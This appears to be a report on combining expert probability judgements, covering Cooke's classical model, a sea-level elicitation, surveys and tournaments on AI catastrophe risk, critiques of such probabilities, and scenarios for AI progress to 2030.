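Experts often still disagree after discussing the evidence and revising their estimates. Pooling combines their probabilities into one. If three experts give a harm a 0.1%, 2% and 30% chance of happening within ten years, the arithmetic mean is 10.7% and the median is 2%. A third common rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.0206, or a probability of about 2%.

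### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts has the correct theory and each is equally likely to be the one. The highest estimate largely determines the mean. The median depends only on the answers in the middle, so it would still be 2% if the most worried expert had said 99%.

The geometric mean of odds gives a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 about as much weight as a move from 1 in 11 to evens. Its advantage over the arithmetic mean is that, if new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether the update comes before or after pooling. But if a single expert gives a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero.

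Changing one answer at a time shows how the rules differ:

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 30% | 10.7% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.0001%, 2%, 30% | 10.7% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 60% | 20.7% | 2% | 3.0% |

If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the probability exceeds 5%, the arithmetic mean supports taking it and the other two rules do not, so the analyst who picks the rule also makes the decision. A reader who sees only the mean also can't tell that nobody on this panel believes the probability is close to 10.7%.

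If experts still disagree after discussion because they have different theories of how a severe harm would happen, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is the safer default, since it gives weight to the chance that the most worried expert is right. However, a single high, badly reasoned estimate can raise the mean a lot.

### Averaging distributions and averaging percentiles

When the question is about a quantity, each expert gives a distribution, usually by stating three percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows that averaging the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles, though simple, can produce a range that the experts themselves consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions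 themselves keeps probability in both experts' ranges.

Averaging experts' percentiles produces overconfident results in practice. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with questions whose answers were known. In 18 of them, a standard statistical test would reject the averaged percentiles' fit to the true values at the 5% level.

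Even an analyst who wants only a best guess does better with full distributions. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true answer, 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from using the median of the averaged distributions.

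### How the classical model weights experts

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. He named it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing. For each question, the experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins. Experts are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

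Let p stand for these expected shares, and s for the shares an expert actually gets on N seed questions. The relative information measures the mismatch between them:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the resulting p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance.

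Take an expert with ten seed questions whose true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins:

- I(s, p) = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044
- 2 × 10 × 0.044 = 0.89, which gives a p-value of 0.83

The score falls quickly as more true values land outside the expert's 90% range:

| True values in each bin | Outside the range | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
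| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 of 10 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question. A perfect score requires at least 20.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into moderate differences in score. They describe two experts with identical 90% ranges, one of whom gave four medians that exactly matched the true values. The model counts an exact match in the lower bin, so this expert's counts across the four bins became 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.39. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good, and recommend at least 15 seed questions. The weights still use the exact scores, so the expert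 with the better medians would get only about half as much weight as the other.

The information score is higher for more concentrated distributions. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's 5th and 95th percentiles and, for seed questions, the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If bin i holds probability pᵢ and covers a share rᵢ of this interval, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions. When the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite their wide range, because almost half the probability lies between 15 and 17.

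An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose expert A has the pattern 1, 4, 4, 1 and an information score of 0.55. Experts B and C both have information scores of 1.15, but B's pattern is 2, 3, 3, 2 and C's is 4, 1, 1, 4. The products of the two scores are about 0.46 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.000006 for C, so A gets 80% of the weight, B gets 20% and C gets practically none. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

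The cutoff encourages honesty because, with it, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating the percentiles they believe. The theory does not determine where the cutoff should be, and analysts often choose the one that makes the pooled distribution score best on the seed questions.

Three percentiles leave the shape of the tail (the unlikely, extreme end of the range) largely undetermined. The classical model spreads the top 5% of the probability evenly between the expert's 95th percentile and the end of the extended interval, and assigns zero probability beyond it. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, a study of the Antarctic ice sheet, found that the projections, especially their tails, depended considerably on how the analysts turned experts' answers into distributions. An assessment body concerned with catastrophes should also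 ask for the 99th percentile.

### Do the weights improve on a simple average?

Most experts score badly on seed questions. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Pooling experts' judgements helps a great deal, even with equal weights. Of 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies, a third of which used equal weights, only 6.7% scored that low.

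Testing whether performance weights do better than equal weights is harder, because the true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known. Researchers instead use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, repeated this for every possible split, and compared the product of the calibration and information scores. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be 0.1%. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42.

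Performance weights have the advantage because they produce narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad. But a reader mainly worried about underestimating the tail may prefer the wider distribution that equal weights give, and the product of the two scores does not reflect that preference.

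Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model performs on new data, removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies, but none in an analysis of 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives a pooled probability of 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert appear four times as credible, so the pooled probability of tails drops to 32%, even though the outcome to be predicted is a tail. This is a flaw in the test. Using 80% of the seed questions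 to set the weights reduces it, but with ten questions that leaves only two for testing.

Cooke co-wrote both of the larger comparisons, which also judge the model by its own scoring rule. A separate team, Eggstaff and colleagues, compared medians instead and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions, which partly answers both concerns. The results also vary widely between studies. In one on San Diego, performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts run the cross-validation for their own panel and consider equal weights if no other weighting scores higher.

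### The ice-sheet elicitation

Ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty in projections of sea-level rise. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 experts at two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. The experts answered 16 seed questions, then gave percentiles for snow accumulation, melting and the discharge of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica under two warming scenarios.

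The organisers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood definitions or baselines. Of the remaining 20, only the eight with calibration scores above 0.01 counted towards the combined distribution. The cutoff that scored best would have left only two experts, but the organisers chose a lower one so that both workshops were represented.

With warming of 2°C by 2100, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 26 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 81. With 5°C, they were 51 and 178 centimetres. Including other causes, such as the expansion of warmer water, raised the 95th percentile for 5°C to 2.4 metres.

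Those high values depend partly on whether bad outcomes tend to occur together. The organisers therefore asked experts, for example, how likely melting in Greenland was to exceed their 95th percentile for it if discharge had already exceeded their 95th percentile for discharge. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level ranges. Its 2021 report, *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, kept the elicitation out of the main projections, which gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. The report used the elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse for a second set of projections, labelled low confidence. Based on these, the IPCC warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. Separating the two sets was a good solution, because planners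 could see the more extreme possibilities without mistaking them for a result on which the models agreed.

An earlier round of the same research, a follow-up with nine experts, shows more clearly how much the weights can matter. Equal weights gave a median of 58 centimetres by 2100 for 3°C of warming, and a 95th percentile of 112. Performance weights, which relied on two of the nine experts, gave 31 and 72. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation of the original study, performance weights had scored 12% lower than equal weights. A coastal planner who saw only the performance-weighted figures would not have known that equal weights gave a median nearly twice as high, or that the evidence for using performance weights was weak.

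### When no seed question resembles the target

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts' scores. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at answering seed questions, but it does not show that they are better at predicting something that has never happened.

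One seed question in the original ice-sheet study asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10. A good answer shows that an expert knows glaciers and can state a sensible range. It is weak evidence that the expert can predict whether West Antarctica's ice cliffs will collapse, since that depends on a process nobody has observed on such a scale. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the same point about all unprecedented phenomena whose causes are poorly understood.

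The problem is worse for AI catastrophes and engineered pandemics than for ice sheets, which glaciologists have measured for decades. Many questions about catastrophes also concern the probability of a single event, and the usual form of the classical model works only for quantities. Cooke proposed a version for event probabilities, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions.

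Small probabilities are especially hard to check. If an expert gives each of a series of independent events a 2% probability and none of them happens, organisers would need about 150 such events to reject her estimate at the 5% level, by the rule of three. No panel will answer that many seed questions, so the scores cannot show whether the expert who said 0.1% or the one who said 2% is better calibrated for rare events.

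### Near-term forecasts as a proxy

Forecasts that can be checked within months are the most promising substitute. Hanea and Nane rank predictions in the target's own field as the best kind of seed question, partly because experts cannot already know the answers. Skill at short-range forecasting also lasts. Colson and Cooke cite a five-year forecasting tournament in which one team identified superforecasters by their record and in effect gave the other 98% of its participants no weight.

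Most near-term forecasts favour people who extrapolate trends well, but a catastrophe may break the trend. Organisers can partly avoid this problem by choosing questions to which the experts' theories give different answers. Suppose one expert gives an AI-enabled attack on a power grid a 30% chance because she expects AI agents to carry out complete intrusions unaided within a year, and another says 0.1% because he does not. Whether agents do so within the year is evidence about the reason for their disagreement. If both expect the same developments until shortly before the attack, no near-term question will distinguish between their theories.

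Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on questions with checkable answers, and they treat accuracy on these as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's estimates of unobservable risks. The same standard suits human experts. It justifies giving little weight to someone whose 90% ranges miss the truth eight times out of ten, but not giving one expert twice the weight of another for doing better on a few seed questions.

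Weighting by near-term accuracy may also change little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to human survival, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. An assessment body can show whether its weights matter by publishing the equally weighted and performance-weighted results next to the individual estimates. If the two results differ as much as they did for the ice sheets, it should present both as possible answers and explain which experts account for the difference.

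## What expert elicitations on AI catastrophe have found

Since 2022, four large exercises have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. For the years up to 2030 alone, the central estimates range from 0.01% to more than 20%. Most of that gap comes from differences in the questions.

### The four exercises

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the contest on threats to human survival mentioned earlier, from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of risk.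 This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, since superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was a questionnaire with no discussion stage. The 2,778 researchers who answered it in October 2023 had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

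The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group that answers regular surveys and gives written reasons for its answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruitment of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

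The most recently published exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave their answers in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For each risk they knew about from a list of 24, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

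| Exercise | Participants | Method | Event | Horizon | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 30 AI experts | Team discussion, reciprocal scoring | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.01%; 2.13%. Experts 0.35%; 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | As above | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |
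| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Single questionnaire | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | None | Median 5% |
| Wave 9, 2026 | Experts from the standing panel | Survey with written reasons | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2100 | Medians: slow progress 0.08%; 2%. Rapid progress 1%; 10% |
| Delphi study, 2025–26 | 272 experts | Three anonymous rounds | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | Means: above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, highest 21.5% |

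### Why the answers differ so much

The Delphi panel's highest figure for 2030 is about 20 times the Wave 9 median for rapid progress and about 270 times the median for slow progress. Most of this gap comes from the studies' different thresholds for catastrophe. Wave 9's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million deaths. An outcome can also count as catastrophic in the Delphi study without killing anyone.

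In Wave 9, estimates depended heavily on the threshold for harm. The same panel also forecast a milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 1% to 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. Experts also gave a 25% chance that the milder event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi panel's figures for its most severe risks.

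The match is not exact because the 16% covers every kind of harm from AI, while the Delphi panel gave similar figures for single risks: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. The Delphi panel therefore still looks more pessimistic, even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

Its financial threshold may be part of the reason. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage counts as catastrophic. American regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. One panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, called the question "severely flawed" and pointed out that 200 graphic designers who each lose a $50,000 income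 for a year already push the damage past $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm, even if society benefits overall. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers losing a year's income would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

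The University of Queensland (2026) kept the "or" between the thresholds when it announced the results, meaning that a catastrophe had to meet only one of them. Readers who remember only the million deaths will think the experts' finding was much more alarming than it was.

The wording of the scenario also raised the Delphi figures. The headline results are for "business as usual", in which nobody adds any protection specific to AI, while the tournament's forecasts allowed for whatever governments and companies might do in response. When the Delphi panel assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. In the AI Impacts survey, the median for human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but it was 10% among respondents asked specifically about such disasters caused by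 loss of control, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause.

The Delphi figures are means, not medians, so a few very worried experts may have raised them. The five-level scale may have raised them further, because people who divide 100% among categories tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20% each. The study did not test for this effect.

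The choice of respondents also has a large effect on the estimates. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question under the same rules, and the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. The Delphi panel had no separate group of generalists, and people who specialise in a risk may have chosen it because it worried them. Individuals who speak publicly are an even more selective sample. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, five times the Wave 9 median for a much smaller disaster under rapid progress.

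Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes beyond the threshold. An organiser could find out by giving one panel both sets of questions.

Combining the estimates for the 18 risks into a chance of at least one catastrophe would be a mistake, because the risks are not independent. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. One disaster could also set off another. A calculation that ignored these links and gave each risk a 10% chance would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability and warn readers not to infer it.

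### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Most participants had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

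By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well when most questions concern quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that don't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

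The institute divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their views on risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. This is the most important result for risk assessment, because it means a government cannot use the accuracy scores to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 2% and the experts' 12%. The test had only 38 questions, few of them closely related to catastrophe, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

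Later forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too low. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

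The standing panel's early answers did no better on that test. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert had expected 75% by 2030. The panel also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for such a feat.

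Forecasts over shorter periods look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions for the end of 2025 and found most of the medians close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, which the forecasters underestimated by 20 percentage points. These forecasters were a different group from Todd's, and they already expected more from AI by the end of 2025 than he expected for a year later.

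This evidence concerns AI's capabilities and revenue and provides little direct information about harm, but it matters to the risk estimates of anyone who thinks faster progress is more dangerous. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they gave extinction a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence, defined here as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who now expect it sooner than they did should, by their own reasoning, move their estimates towards 1%.

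### The objection to using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters cannot estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by counting similar cases, the way an insurer does with drivers, because there are none. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps estimate how likely developers are to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it.

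Another way to estimate a risk with no record of past harm is to calculate it from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

The remaining way to judge forecasters is by their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for overstating small probabilities. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

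They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of model weights, owes them reasons they could accept, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones occur often enough to test forecasters. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the standing panel, whose first three surveys mainly covered capabilities, adoption and social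 effects.

### Replies to the objection

If two forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects both scores alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to compare them, about 1,000 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. The figures of a hundred million and a trillion assume that the forecasters answer different questions, so the earlier claim about scoring is too strong. The direct check from the previous section, counting how many supposedly rare events happen, needs only about 300 independent events for an estimate of 1%. Organisers can therefore detect whether forecasters exaggerate the probability of rare events, but only when there are hundreds of such events. The objection that skill may not carry over to AI catastrophe still applies.

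Researchers' forecasting record also weakens the suspicion that they are biased. If enthusiasm for AI had distorted their judgement, they should have overestimated its progress, but they underestimated it. They could still be exaggerating the harm that a given level of capability would cause, and nobody has tested whether they are.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends putting probabilities on unique events. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. The accountability argument holds for forecasts of AI progress but hardly for forecasts of extinction, because no one would survive to check them.

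A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a better reply, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor assert both. The commenter agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but added that those policies should also help if the risk is high.

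A government that turns down a precaution is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were too low to justify the cost, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly answer that cheap measures, such as incident reporting, are worth adopting at almost any probability, but a government still has to decide about expensive ones.

A median forecast should not be treated as a measurement of risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even after months of discussion, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. No costly policy should depend on whether the true figure is 3%, the AI experts' median, or 0.38%, the superforecasters' median.

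### What remains useful

Differences between conditional forecasts are more informative than the levels, because the ratio between two probabilities stays correct if every expert exaggerates both by the same factor. In Wave 9, the median risk of catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for both 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The share of all catastrophic risk that the median expert attributed to AI rose from roughly 30% to 67%.

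The ratio does not show how much a policy would reduce the risk. AI might progress slowly because the technology stalls or because governments restrict it, and the risk could differ between the two cases. Cost-benefit analysis also needs the absolute difference in risk, which would be distorted if respondents exaggerated both estimates by the same factor.

Rankings can help a government decide which risks to examine first, as long as it doesn't put much weight on small differences. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. Different experts rated different risks, and a risk rated by more pessimistic experts will rank higher. The order can also change with the level of harm being considered. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity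 by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various threats.

Elicitation is also useful for locating disagreement. The tournament's follow-up survey suggested that experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about what would happen once advanced AI existed, rather than when it would arrive. When both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, experts still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, so the gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposing camps to look for near-term events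 that would change their minds.

Some forecasters in Wave 9 wrote that they gave low probabilities because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. An assessment body can investigate this expectation by studying how, and how quickly, governments have responded to AI incidents so far.

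## Building a range of scenarios

The Wave 9 forecasts depended heavily on whether experts assumed slow or rapid AI progress. Writing such assumptions down as a set of scenarios shows decision-makers how wide a range of futures to plan for.

### The steps

1. **Choose the uncertainties that matter.** A factor is worth varying if a change in it could change the decision. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* vary the speed of AI progress, but also how widely people adopt AI and how far nations cooperate.
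2. **Set the outer bounds.** Many researchers report ranges that cover 90% to 99% of the probability. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that safety regulators and defence planners routinely prepare for dangers far less likely than 1%. It also warns against copying the range of earlier published scenarios, since many of these reuse one another.
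3. **Check each scenario for consistency.** If investment in AI collapses but progress speeds up, the authors have to explain how. If they give several computer models the same inputs, as the 1985 ozone assessment did, they should let the results differ. Forcing the results to match hides disagreement about how the world works.
4. **Attach early indicators.** The authors write down in advance which measurements would favour which scenario. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching tests on real-world tasks, qualitatively new abilities, and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs. They put that last rate at about threefold a year but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, twofold compounds to 16 and sixfold to about 1,300.
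5. **Test every option against every scenario.** The aim, according to the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, is a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions.

The scenarios must also not assume the outcome of the decision they are meant to inform. *Global-Change Scenarios* gives the example of analysts who leave out high-emissions scenarios because they assume strict climate policy, then use the remaining scenarios to argue that strict policy is unnecessary. Analysts assessing AI risk would make the same mistake if they assumed that governments would respond to early accidents, then cited the resulting low risk as a reason for governments not to respond.

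### Four scenarios for AI in 2030

The scenarios in the 2026 Safety Report come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper based on evidence up to October 2025.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Pathway | Historical analogue | Software task length, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with close supervision | Larger models stop improving, investment drops, or no major new method appears | Airliner speeds, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960 | 4 hours |
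| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | Current methods mature, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" of the 1940s to 1960s | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long digital projects under general direction | Training runs keep growing, and developers largely overcome weak memory and learning | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years | 24 days |
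| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work | Growth in computing power, new breakthroughs, and AI that speeds up AI research | The falling cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 | Over a month |

The last column gives the length of software task that AI completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long a human expert needs. Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. They allowed one more doubling if progress stalls. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each comes 10% faster. They count a day as 24 hours, so "2 days" means 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week, and "24 days" means about 14 working weeks.

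They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary", and the timing depends heavily on it. By their calculation, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster.

Other technologies have followed each of these paths, but this is not evidence that AI will follow any particular one. Airliners, for example, stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Hobbs and colleagues list possible limits for AI, such as electricity supply from around 2030, but nobody knows whether these would stop progress or only slow it.

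They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues", but with low confidence, and considered a much wider range plausible. Seven of the nine experts they interviewed, including Bengio, also worked on the Safety Report, so the report's use of the scenarios is not an independent endorsement.

### How the scenarios compare with late 2026

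The figure for stalled progress was out of date when the paper appeared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Both estimates exceed the scenario's figure of 4 hours for 2030.

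METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is close to the 48 hours that the "slows" scenario gives for mid-2030.

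Hobbs and colleagues published no figures for the years in between, but their assumptions imply that by November 2026 task length would have reached about 10 hours if progress continued at the old rate and less than 15 if it accelerated. The measured figure is well above both. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, AI would reach the 24-day mark in early 2029, more than a year earlier than in the "continues" scenario.

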